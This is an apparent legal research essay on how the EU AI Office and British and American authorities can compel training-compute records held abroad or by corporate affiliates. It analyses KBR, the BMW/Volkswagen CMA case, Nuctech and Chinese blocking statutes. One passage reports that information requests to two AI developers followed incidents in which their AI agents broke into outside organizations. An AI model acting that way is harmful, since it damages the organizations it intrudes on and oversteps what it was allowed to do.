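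The Act gives the Commission no power to demand records from a cloud company that only rented out the machines. Article 91 requests go to the provider or its representative. The definition of "operator" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organizations that use an AI system), representatives, importers and distributors, but not the company that runs the servers.

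The EU could have given the Commission a broader power in the AI Act, as it did in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 67 of that law lets the Commission demand information from the platform and from any other business that may reasonably know about the suspected violation. A similar clause in the AI Act would at least give the Commission a basis for requesting information from the American operator, though the Commission would still need leverage to get an answer.

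For now, the European Commission can only ask data center operators to volunteer their billing records. Under the implementing regulation, the developer's outside lawyers and experts may see those records, which is a lot to ask of an operator that wants to keep the developer as a customer. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, wants stronger protection for third parties in the parallel draft on AI systems. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission also announced a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. An engineer who used it to share a copy of the scheduler log could help more in this case than all the formal powers.

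### What a refusal costs

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the fictional developer had a turnover of €2 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €60 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Article 101 puts ignoring an information request or denying access under the same 3% cap as other violations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures match Article 99, which penalizes giving false information to national authorities. Under a single cap, refusing is not automatically cheaper for a developer than revealing a violation. If refusal cost at most 1% and the hidden violation up to 3%, a guilty developer could save money by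 refusing.

Noncompliance may still be attractive, because the Commission has to catch a violation before it can fine the company, and Article 101 has no daily penalty for a company that keeps refusing. For AI systems, by contrast, the Digital Omnibus allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the violation to impose the fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. That is long enough to find a bill showing that the developer rented chips it denied renting, if the operator still has the bill.

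### The first requests, in 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the August requests in remarks to Euractiv, published in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the recipients. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests had gone to dozens of companies.

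Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questions about security to selected developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The security questions covered protection against model theft, safeguards for physical infrastructure, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

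In October she said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, names the two companies as recipients and links the requests to incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organizations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

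None of these descriptions mentions training compute. The letters may contain unpublished questions, and a question about physical infrastructure could incidentally produce a list of data centers. But the Commission was reacting to hacking incidents and copyright complaints, and there is no public sign that it has asked a developer to prove a compute figure.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company may decline a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 has no separate category for simple requests and requires the provider to supply the information. The title may therefore have no legal effect, but a developer that wanted to withhold records could claim it thought the reply was voluntary. A demand for compute records modeled on these letters should state that an answer is compulsory.

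### What American authorities could ask for

American state laws would be little help in the fictional case, because the model was trained with too little compute to be covered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about eight times what the fictional model used.

For a larger model, California's compute count includes later fine-tuning and makes no exception for training abroad, but the law does not require the developer to report the total or the location of the machines. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents. An official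 could learn a great deal from these documents about how a company tests for dangerous capabilities without learning anything about a cluster in Malaysia. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and could ask for compute records in a dispute over whether the law applies, but the developer would have to answer only if an American court had jurisdiction over it.

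New York's law is similar, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a register of large developers. The register lists the developers but doesn't show which chips trained a model.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. If the audit covers compute, the auditor could compare the developer's claims with bills and logs, including those from foreign sites. Much will depend on what the developer has to show the auditor, because auditors work from the client's records and cannot force the landlord of a foreign data center to hand over anything.

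The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can issue a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony. It can send one to anyone who may have relevant material, including third parties, whom Article 91 does not cover.

In the 1970s the agency sent such an order, a subpoena, by registered mail to the Paris headquarters of the glassmaker Saint-Gobain. France protested, and in 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no authority to serve a compulsory order abroad by mail. The judges reasoned that delivering the order was itself an exercise of American power on French soil, which is the same problem that the Lotus rule on enforcement addresses.

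A statute from the same year allows the FTC to serve its demands abroad under the rules for foreign service in American civil cases. In China, this usually means going through the Chinese authorities under an international treaty, which is slow and lets them object that the demand infringes China's sovereignty. If the company still refuses, a federal court in Washington can order it to comply, but only if the company has enough connection to the United States to give the court jurisdiction under the Constitution.

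To investigate, the FTC would also need to suspect an unfair or deceptive practice that affects Americans, because it has no compute threshold to enforce. Misleading American customers about training compute might qualify if the figure mattered to their decision to buy, but giving a false figure only to EU regulators probably would not.

### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

If the fictional developer sold only in Asia, the EU would have no basis for jurisdiction, and the Commission could not demand its training records, however much compute it had used. The same applies to a model that a company outside Europe keeps only for its own research. This limit is sensible for a product law, but it leaves out some models that a government worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know about.

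A company other than the developer can also bring a model to the EU market. Suppose the developer clearly excludes the EU from its license, but a German company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the German company then counts as the model's provider. The Commission would have a legal right to demand information from this company, which has an address, a bank account and good reason to cooperate. But the company wouldn't have the training records needed to answer.

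Conversely, a developer may sell in Europe but have nothing there to seize. National courts can enforce a Commission fine against the developer's bank accounts and property in the EU, or against money that European customers owe it, but they cannot collect the fine in Shanghai. A developer that offers its model as a free download may have no European revenue. The Commission could still restrict the model's sale, but copies that people have already downloaded would remain in use.

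The fictional developer is an easier target, and will probably answer an Article 91 request by promptly sending orderly home logs. If the investigator then asks about the Malaysian cluster by name, the developer can reply that the contract, bills and scheduler logs belong to a separate company in Singapore.

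## Reaching records held by a foreign parent or affiliate

The developer's reply, that the records belong to a separate company in Singapore, rests on the basic rule of company law that each company in a group is its own legal person, with its own property and duties, even if one shareholder owns them all. An order to one company therefore does not automatically bind the others. Whether the investigator can overcome this objection depends mostly on the wording of the law behind the request, as two British cases show. In both, an authority demanded records that a foreign parent company kept abroad, but only one succeeded.

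### KBR: a general power stops at the border

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), a British agency that investigates major fraud and bribery, was investigating a British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American engineering company. Section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 lets the SFO require the person under investigation "or any other person" to produce documents, and refusing is a crime. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021), the subsidiary handed over some documents in 2017 but said that its parent held any others. The parent had never carried on business in Britain.

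That July, officers of the parent came to London to meet the SFO at its request. At the meeting, the SFO handed one of them a notice demanding documents from the United States. Qureshi, O'Shea and colleagues (2021) call this "rather theatrical" in *Case Comment*. A lower court upheld the notice because the parent had a "sufficient connection" to Britain. As Mondaq's *KBR v SFO* explains, the payments under investigation had needed the parent's approval, and its treasury had made them.

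The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the SFO. It presumed that Parliament does not intend its laws to bind foreigners abroad unless it makes that clear. This presumption comes partly from international law and partly from comity, the respect that states show for one another's authority. The court found nothing in the 1987 Act to displace it. The SFO argued that serious fraud is often international, so the power would be ineffective if it stopped at the border. The court answered that Parliament had provided another route, mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally gathers evidence for another, with safeguards on how the evidence may be used. It thought it unlikely that Parliament also meant the SFO to bypass that route by threatening foreign companies with prosecution.

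The judges also refused to keep the "sufficient connection" test as a compromise, because that would have meant rewriting the statute. The ruling weakens the position of a compute investigator with a similarly general power. The investigator can often show that a foreign parent planned and paid for the training run, but the SFO lost even though KBR's parent had approved and made the suspect payments.

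The ruling protects foreign companies, but it does not protect records just because they are stored abroad. Both sides accepted that a British company would have had to produce its own documents from abroad. Qureshi and colleagues add that the ruling does not cover foreign companies that do business in Britain. The SFO's case against KBR later collapsed (Astraea Group, *SFO fraud case against KBR collapses following UK Supreme Court ruling*).

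### Volkswagen and BMW: a duty on the whole group

In March 2022 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into whether carmakers had colluded over the recycling of old vehicles. It suspected that they had agreed important parts of the scheme abroad. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024), the CMA sent a notice to BMW's British subsidiary, its German parent and "any other legal entities within the same undertaking", asking for records of meetings and messages between staff. The subsidiary replied that it could not "access or call for" documents held by group companies outside Britain. The parent refused to answer, and the CMA fined it £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, the legal maximum. Volkswagen's German parent went to court over a similar notice.

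Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 allows the CMA to require "any person" to produce documents. That phrase is no clearer about foreigners than the wording in KBR. But under section 59, a person "includes any undertaking", a term Parliament took from European competition law. There, an undertaking is an economic unit that may consist of several companies, all answerable for what the unit does.

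The Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court, sitting together, ruled for the carmakers in 2023. They called the CMA's reading "aggressively extraterritorial" because a notice to one small British subsidiary would bind every company in the group worldwide. In their view, only companies with a British connection had to respond, and only with documents under their own control, including those held abroad or through "controlled subsidiaries". Even on this narrow reading, a parent that had to respond would have to fetch records from the subsidiaries it controls, which the fictional developer says it cannot do.

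The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2024. On foreign reach, it relied on the purpose of the power. The ban on cartels covers agreements that companies make abroad and carry out in Britain, and the CMA's power to open an investigation covers the same agreements. Section 26 exists "for the purposes of an investigation", so the judges saw no reason to think that Parliament wanted it to have a narrower reach. If the power ended at the border, cartels could organize offshore and be "more or less immune from investigation". The judges distinguished KBR because Parliament had not built a parallel system of legal assistance for competition cases, and because refusing a CMA notice led to a civil penalty, not a prosecution.

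The SFO had made much the same argument about effectiveness and lost, but the CMA succeeded because the rest of its statute was plainly about conduct abroad.

As for the British subsidiaries, the judges held that the CMA may assume that a company served with a notice has access to all the documents of its undertaking. The company cannot defend itself by saying that it has no legal power over its parent, because how the group complies is an internal matter. A company that did not know how far its group extended might have a reasonable excuse, but the judges thought this unlikely.

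The CMA accepted that a power to demand documents abroad has practical limits. Its lawyer told the court that a raid on foreign premises was "out of the question" and that penalties could be hard to enforce against a foreign company. In 2018 the European Commission told the OECD that, in competition cases, it had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines on companies outside the European Economic Area. Instead, it often sent the request to a European subsidiary and asked it to answer for the whole undertaking. A group-wide duty is most useful when the foreign company refuses, because the authority can then fine a local one.

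### The appeal and the 2024 Act

BMW and Volkswagen appealed. The UK Supreme Court's *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG (Appellant) v Competition and Markets Authority (Respondent)* lists the questions as whether section 26 applies abroad and whether a notice can make one company produce documents over which it has no "corporate, contractual, or legal control".

The Supreme Court never answered them. In June 2025 BMW withdrew its appeal as part of a settlement, and the CMA cut BMW's penalty to zero, according to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025). Volkswagen also withdrew its appeal. The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore stands, and lower courts in England and Wales must follow it.

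By then the CMA had finished the cartel case. In April 2025 it fined carmakers and two trade associations about £77.7 million, in a decision addressed to both German parents among others. The fined companies had admitted their part in return for a 20% discount, and Mercedes-Benz paid nothing because it had reported the conduct. The CMA could sustain a long dispute over documents because it had an informer. A compute investigator without one might have to wait for the documents. More than three years passed between the notice to BMW and the end of its appeal, and scheduler logs may not be kept that long.

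Parliament had meanwhile inserted section 44B into the Competition Act through the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. It lets the CMA send a section 26 notice to a person outside the United Kingdom and demand documents held abroad. A foreign recipient must either be under investigation or have a UK connection, and carrying on business in the UK is enough to establish that connection. According to Green, White and colleagues (2025) in *A New Legal Dawn for Big Tech in the UK*, this part of the 2024 Act took effect on 1 January 2025.

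While the Act was still a bill, Macfarlanes' *A win for the CMA* predicted that any appeal would set no meaningful precedent because the new wording would close the gap. That is right about notices to foreign companies, but less convincing about BMW's other question, because section 44B does not settle whether a British subsidiary must produce records that only its parent controls. If a foreign parent ignored a valid notice and all the assets within reach belonged to the subsidiary, the CMA would still have to rely on the Court of Appeal's reading of "undertaking".

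The 2024 Act also made refusal much more expensive. According to Ashurst's *DMCC Act*, the cap on fixed penalties rose from £30,000 to 1% of turnover, and the cap on daily penalties rose from £15,000 to 5% of daily turnover. If the fictional developer, with its turnover of €2 billion, ignored a CMA notice, it could face a fixed penalty of €20 million and about €274,000 for each day of delay. After roughly five months, the total would pass €60 million, the most it could be fined under the EU's AI Act. Companies must now also preserve relevant documents once they know or suspect that an investigation is likely, even if they have not received a formal notice.

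### The American test: possession, custody or control

American courts ask whether the company that received a demand has "possession, custody, or control" of the documents, wherever they are kept. The phrase comes from the federal rules for civil lawsuits, and it also appears in the law that lets the Federal Trade Commission issue civil investigative demands. In 1983 a federal appeals court in New York said that the test was control, not location, and upheld an order requiring the Swiss commodity trading company Marc Rich to produce records from Switzerland or pay $50,000 for each day it failed to comply.

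American courts disagree about what control means. Some require a legal right to obtain the documents on demand, which can come from a contract or from owning the company that holds them. The federal appeals court that covers California applied this test in a 1999 price-fixing case, *In re Citric Acid Litigation*. The plaintiffs wanted the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to produce records held by the Swiss firm of the same name. The two belonged to one international network, but neither could give the other orders, so the court refused. It reasoned that ordering a company to produce documents it has no right to obtain will often be futile.

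Other courts, including those in New York, require only a practical ability to get the documents. In *Cooper Industries v. British Aerospace* (1984), a New York court ordered an American company that dealt in British Aerospace planes to produce documents held by its British affiliate. The company worked with the planes every day, and the judge did not believe it could do so without access to such documents.

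Under either version, a parent usually controls the records of a wholly owned subsidiary, since it can replace directors who refuse to hand them over. It is harder to show that a subsidiary controls its parent's records. Courts have found such control where the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent in the deal under dispute, where the two companies operated as one business, or where the subsidiary routinely obtained similar records for its own work. The side that wants the documents has to prove control.

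Suppose the fictional developer had an American subsidiary that sold access to the model. The subsidiary would probably get price lists and technical descriptions from China whenever it needed them, and a New York court might well order it to produce more of the same. A court would be less likely to order it to produce scheduler logs from Malaysia, because the subsidiary wouldn't need them to sell access. That could change if the subsidiary also employed engineers who monitored training runs, because they would need the logs to do their jobs.

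The practical-ability test is probably better for investigators, but it is less predictable. If the parent refuses to cooperate, a subsidiary can be required to produce records it cannot get. The legal-right test avoids this problem but lets a company keep its records out of reach by choosing which affiliate holds them.

### Who is the "provider" under the AI Act?

The AI Act expressly applies to providers outside the EU, so KBR's main argument would not help the developer in Brussels. It is unclear which companies in the developer's group have to answer.

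Article 3 defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Article 91 requires that provider or its representative to supply information. Neither article uses the word "undertaking" to extend the duty to the rest of the provider's group. The Act does mention groups elsewhere, as in Article 75's rule on systems built on a model from the same group. A court could reasonably infer that lawmakers would have mentioned the group in Article 91 if they had wanted the duty to cover all of it.

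The Commission could reply, as the CMA did, that a narrow reading defeats the purpose of the law. The compute threshold counts every operation in the training run, whichever company rented the chips, so a provider should not be able to hide some of those operations in an affiliate. EU judges often give weight to such arguments. But this one supports making the provider disclose what its affiliates did more strongly than it supports fining an affiliate that is not a provider.

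This weakens the method the Commission uses in competition cases. The Commission cannot send an Article 91 request to the developer's sales office in Amsterdam and fine the office for failing to produce records held in China, unless the office is itself the provider.

In the fictional case, the developer is both the provider and the Singapore subsidiary's parent, which helps the Commission. A different corporate structure could make the records much harder to reach. The table shows how the American tests and a British-style group duty would apply to four arrangements. "Friendly company" means the variant in which a friendly businessman, not the developer, owns the Singapore company.

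| Company asked | Company with the records | Legal right to get them? | Practical ability? | Group-wide duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own Singapore subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Sister company with the same parent | Usually not | If the developer's staff can get the records | Yes |
| Developer | Friendly company in Singapore | Only if a contract grants it | If the developer's staff can get the records | Only if the company in effect follows the developer's orders |
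| Amsterdam sales office | Developer in China | Usually not | If the office uses such records in its work | Yes |

A friendly company in which the developer holds no shares is the hardest to classify. EU competition judges treat a parent and subsidiary as one undertaking when the subsidiary "essentially carries out the instructions" of the parent, and they consider economic and organizational links as well as legal ones. An authority with a group-wide power could argue that a friendly company belongs to the same unit as the developer if its only business is renting chips for the developer. The Commission would have to make that argument under Article 91, which does not use the word "undertaking".

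Article 91 does not use the American test either, and it does not limit requests to documents in the provider's possession. It is most sensibly read as requiring a provider to supply what it knows and what it can obtain. On that reading, the fictional developer has to get the Singapore records. A sole shareholder may have no general right to inspect a company's files, but it can appoint directors who do. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it for failing to supply the information, without having to establish power over the subsidiary.

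EU courts have not yet tested this reading, so the investigator should also ask for records that the developer holds. Its engineers planned the run and received the finished parameters, and they probably discussed the Malaysian chips in messages stored in China. The rent for the chips should also appear in the developer's group accounts, since a parent normally has to include its subsidiaries' spending, and the developer cannot claim that those accounts belong to a company in Singapore. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2.88 million chip-hours in the fictional case would cost $5.76 million.

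### Testing a claim of no access

BMW's British subsidiary said that it could not access its parent's documents. The Court of Appeal treated that as irrelevant, but the same claim may decide a case under a law that imposes no group-wide duty, so an investigator should check whether it is true. The company can list the shared systems its staff log in to and the folders they are allowed to open. Old emails may show that someone in the local office asked headquarters for similar files and got them the same day.

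Search powers increasingly cover data that staff can reach from the premises. According to Ashurst, the 2024 Act expanded the CMA's power, when carrying out a search warrant, to obtain electronic information held elsewhere, including by using equipment it finds on site. In its dispute with the scanner maker Nuctech, the European Commission has sought comparable access to email accounts stored in China.

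The fictional developer's Amsterdam office is therefore of more interest to investigators than its legal position suggests. If AI Office officials could lawfully inspect it as part of their supervision of the chatbot, they might find an employee whose laptop can open the training logs in China. They would have to act quickly, because headquarters can cancel a login in minutes. If they sent a letter a week before the inspection asking what the office could access, headquarters would probably cut off that access before they arrived.

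A company that can access the files may still say it is not allowed to hand them over. BMW's German parent told the CMA that answering voluntarily could breach German and EU data-protection law. A developer in China could cite Chinese laws that forbid it to give data to foreign authorities without government approval.

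## Laws that forbid companies to answer foreign investigators

A blocking statute is a law that forbids people or companies to comply with certain foreign laws or investigations. The fictional developer could cite several Chinese blocking statutes to justify keeping its logs from the Commission. Some would expose it to punishment for answering, but others don't cover the records the Commission wants, and a company that doesn't want to answer has no reason to point that out.

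### What Chinese law forbids

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so the ban covers a spreadsheet of chip counts as well as a secret design. The article doesn't specify which office decides, what it should consider or how quickly it must reply.

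Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, sets the same rule for personal information. A scheduler log usually contains personal information because it records who started each job. Counting chip-hours doesn't require names, so the developer could avoid most of this problem by deleting them.

Both articles apply only to data stored in China. In the fictional case, the home cluster's logs need approval, but the American operator's bills don't, and neither do the logs for the rented chips if the Singapore subsidiary keeps them in Singapore or Malaysia.

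The largest corporate fine for breaking Article 36 is 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000), about a hundredth of the €60 million the developer could owe in Brussels. But after a serious breach, Chinese authorities may also revoke the company's business license and fine the responsible employees personally. A company whose founders and staff live in China will consider these penalties as well as the size of the two fines.

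### Similar laws in Europe

France passed Law 68-678 in 1968 and widened it in 1980, largely in reaction to American antitrust cases. Its broadest clause forbids anyone to request, look for or hand over economic or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through a treaty or another lawful route. Because the ban covers requests as well as disclosures, a foreign investigator who emails a French data center for its logs could be committing an offense. Since 2022, companies that receive such a request have had to report it to an office in the economy ministry, which gives an opinion within a month on whether the law applies.

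Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who, in Switzerland and without permission, does work for a foreign state that is reserved for public officials. Gathering evidence can count, whatever the information, because Swiss law leaves that work to the courts even in civil cases. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld a fine of 10,000 francs on an asset manager who had sent client files to the US Justice Department.

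The EU's own limits would matter if an American investigator were examining chips in Europe. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign order to disclose personal data has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement. A company may still send the data if the regulation allows the transfer on another ground.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data, such as records of chip-hours. Cloud companies must prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU where disclosure would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, they may comply with a conflicting demand only if the foreign legal system requires demands to be specific, proportionate and reasoned, and lets a court review objections and consider the interests that EU law protects. Even then,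 they must hand over as little data as possible. A request for one tenant's chip-hours over 60 days would be much more likely to succeed than a request for an operator's whole customer database.

| Law | Who must obey | Heaviest penalty | Way to get permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | Organizations and people in China | 5 million yuan; loss of business license | Approval by the competent authority |
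| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Anyone handling personal information stored in China | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover; loss of business license | Approval by the competent authority |
| France, Law 68-678 | Anyone gathering evidence for foreign proceedings | Six months in prison; €18,000, or €90,000 for a company | Treaty procedure |
| Switzerland, Criminal Code, Article 271 | Anyone acting on Swiss soil | Three years in prison, more in serious cases | Government authorization or treaty procedure |
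| EU, GDPR, Article 48 | Companies handling personal data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | International agreement or another ground for transfer |
| EU, Data Act, Article 32 | Cloud and other data-processing companies | Set by each member state | International agreement or the conditions on foreign law |

The EU has blocking rules of its own, so the Commission can hardly object to other countries' rules in principle. But a European cloud company can use the conditions in Article 32 to work out roughly which foreign demands it may answer, while a company in China has to ask for permission and can't predict the answer from Article 36.

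### Nuctech: emails on a server in China

The closest precedent for the fictional case involves Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned company that sells airport scanners and other security equipment in Europe through subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the European Commission investigate whether money from non-EU governments distorts competition within the EU. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the subsidiaries' offices unannounced. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* describes this as the Commission's first raid under that law.

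The inspectors asked for several employees' mailboxes. According to the General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens and that their emails were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission asked the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and told them to produce the contents by the day the inspection resumed, which it later set as 27 May. On 29 May, the subsidiaries sued to annul the inspection decision and the requests that followed, and asked the court to suspend them all in the meantime.

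Their lawyers argued that the Commission's powers end at the EU's border, and that it may examine only information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". They also argued that compliance would force the group to break Chinese law, including criminal law. They cited the two articles on foreign authorities, another article of the Data Security Law, and the law on state secrets.

On 12 August 2024 the General Court's president refused to suspend the requests. The regulation covers conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, so in his view the Commission must be able to request information from companies abroad. Otherwise, he reasoned, companies in Europe would have a reason to store their data elsewhere to thwart investigations.

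The president was not persuaded that the subsidiaries couldn't get the emails. They had not explained why, and had not denied that laptops connected to the Chinese servers could open them. The subsidiaries also had not shown that the Chinese criminal provisions covered these emails or that they had applied for permission to send them, and they had suggested no lawful alternative. He added that, in any case, the validity of a Commission decision depends on EU law, not Chinese law.

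The president decided only whether the subsidiaries' case looked strong enough to justify a suspension, and he expressly left the main action open. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) therefore goes too far in reading the order as a ruling that the EU may demand whatever computers in a European office can technically open. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers* points out that a company can still, in principle, argue that a request would make it break foreign law. Nuctech's subsidiaries made this argument only in general terms and without evidence, so a better-prepared company might do better.

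The subsidiaries appealed. In March 2025 a judge at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that they had not shown an urgent need for suspension, according to MLex's *Nuctech loses interim case at EU Court of Justice against subsidy raid* (2025). The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 11 December 2025, as Agence Europe's *Unfair foreign subsidies* reported.

The General Court heard the main action on 14 April 2026. By then the dispute was about 21 mailboxes. *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (VBB, 2026), by Nuctech's own law firm, stresses that the company had archived the mailboxes in China before it was under any suspicion, and that Chinese rules required approval to export them. At the hearing, Nuctech warned the judges against interfering in how companies organize their computer systems, according to *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*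 (Crofts, 2026). The Commission's lawyers answered that companies active in the European market must obey its rules and not hinder investigations.

If the place of storage decides the matter, any corporate group can put its records out of reach by choosing the right country for its servers. But a rule based on access may force a Dutch subsidiary to break the law of the country where the server is located, because its staff have a password. The judges could reach a compromise through their interpretation of "accessible", since an employee may no longer be able to open an archived mailbox they once used. That interpretation could also affect old scheduler logs, which companies often archive in the same way.

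The main action was still pending in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, and there appears to be no judgment yet.

### Decree No. 835 and the notice of May 2026

The day before the hearing, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published the text of a new State Council decree, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), which lawyers call Decree No. 835. The State Council is China's cabinet, so the decree outranks ministry rules. Unlike Article 36, it lets the government act against a particular foreign investigation.

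The Ministry of Justice, together with other departments, decides whether a foreign measure is "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate link to the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of Chinese citizens and organizations. It may also consider unspecified "other factors". If it finds the measure improper, the ministry may publish a notice, after which no organization or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so.

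A Chinese citizen or organization that truly needs to comply may ask the ministry for an exemption, giving the facts, the reasons and the scope. The text does not provide for applications by foreign companies, so in the fictional case the developer could apply, but the Singapore subsidiary and the American operator apparently could not.

The consequences of ignoring the ban depend on whether the ministry has also issued a prohibition order. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* shows that the main penalties apply to breaches of such an order or of countermeasures. They include fines and restrictions on trade, travel and sending data abroad. If there is only a notice, officials may inspect a suspected helper, summon it for an interview and order it to correct its conduct. Chinese companies that suffer losses may sue the helper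 in a Chinese court. If foreign companies take part, the government may also put them on a Malicious Entity List, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them.

The South China Morning Post quoted the European Chamber of Commerce in China on the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion". The chamber represents companies with an obvious interest, but the list of factors supports its point.

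On 15 May 2026 the ministry used the decree for the first time, announcing that the EU's cross-border investigation of Chinese entities in the Nuctech case was improper and that no organization or individual may carry it out or assist with it. In Geopolitechs' translation, the justice ministry complained that the EU had violated international law by arbitrarily demanding broad and unnecessary information located in China. The commerce ministry added that the EU had forced Chinese banks to cooperate and asked for material unrelated to the investigation. In January 2025 the commerce ministry had already classified the EU's practices under the regulation as trade barriers.

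China's complaint about breadth has some merit, since foreign-subsidy investigations can demand years of financial records from every company in a group. But the ministries did not identify any excessive request, so neither the Commission nor Nuctech could resolve the complaint by narrowing a request. Their legal argument is also weak. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, observes that the ministries never mentioned the link between the conduct and the EU, although it is one of the decree's own criteria. That link was probably the weakest part of China's case, because the Commission had sent its requests to companies registered in the EU about their business there.

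Commentators disagree about what the notice did. Geopolitechs calls it a blocking order. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* distinguishes it from a prohibition order and reports that the ministry had not publicly issued any such order or put anyone on the Malicious Entity List. CMS appears to be right, so someone who helped the Commission with the Nuctech case would face lawsuits and possible listing, but not yet the penalties for breaching an order. Commentators also disagree about who the ban covers. China Justice Observer's *China Rejects EU Data Demands in First Case Countering Foreign Improper Jurisdiction* (2026) applies it to organizations and individuals in China. Mei reads it as covering anyone, which the wording supports, though enforcing it against a company with no assets in China would be largely symbolic.

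Nuctech no longer has to persuade European judges by itself that China forbids disclosure, which was a weakness in its case, because the Chinese government has announced this in the notice. But the notice may not help much in the pending action. The General Court's president had held that judges should assess an inspection decision on the facts known when the Commission adopted it, and the Commission adopted this one two years before the notice. Mei expects the Commission to disregard the notice, because companies that choose to do business in the EU generally cannot use foreign rules to escape mandatory EU ones.

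The ministry issued another notice on 19 August 2026, about the EU's foreign-subsidy investigation of the online retailer JD.com. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) described the notice as a ban on complying with "certain" cross-border measures. According to CMS, the ministry did not dispute that the EU may review the case, but did not specify which requests it objected to. Suppliers, customers and banks therefore have to guess whether they may answer the Commission's questions.

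China's older blocking rules, the commerce ministry's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), are less relevant. They cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries, so they don't apply to a request for a developer's chip logs. They were written with sanctions in mind, and the ministry first used them to block a measure in May 2026, to shield five Chinese companies from American sanctions over Iranian oil.

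### How American courts weigh a foreign ban

American judges weigh a foreign ban against the need for the evidence. The leading case began with the crash of a small French-built plane in Iowa in 1980. People injured in the crash sued the manufacturers, including the state-owned Aérospatiale, and asked for documents kept in France. The companies replied that Law 68-678 made disclosure a crime. They wanted the plaintiffs to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts request evidence through the other country's authorities.

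In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that the treaty was optional, and that a blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence. But it told judges to consider comity in each case, and it listed the factors that usually matter:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
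- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, and how far disclosure would harm those of the other state

Many lower courts also consider how much hardship disclosure would cause the company and whether the company has acted in good faith.

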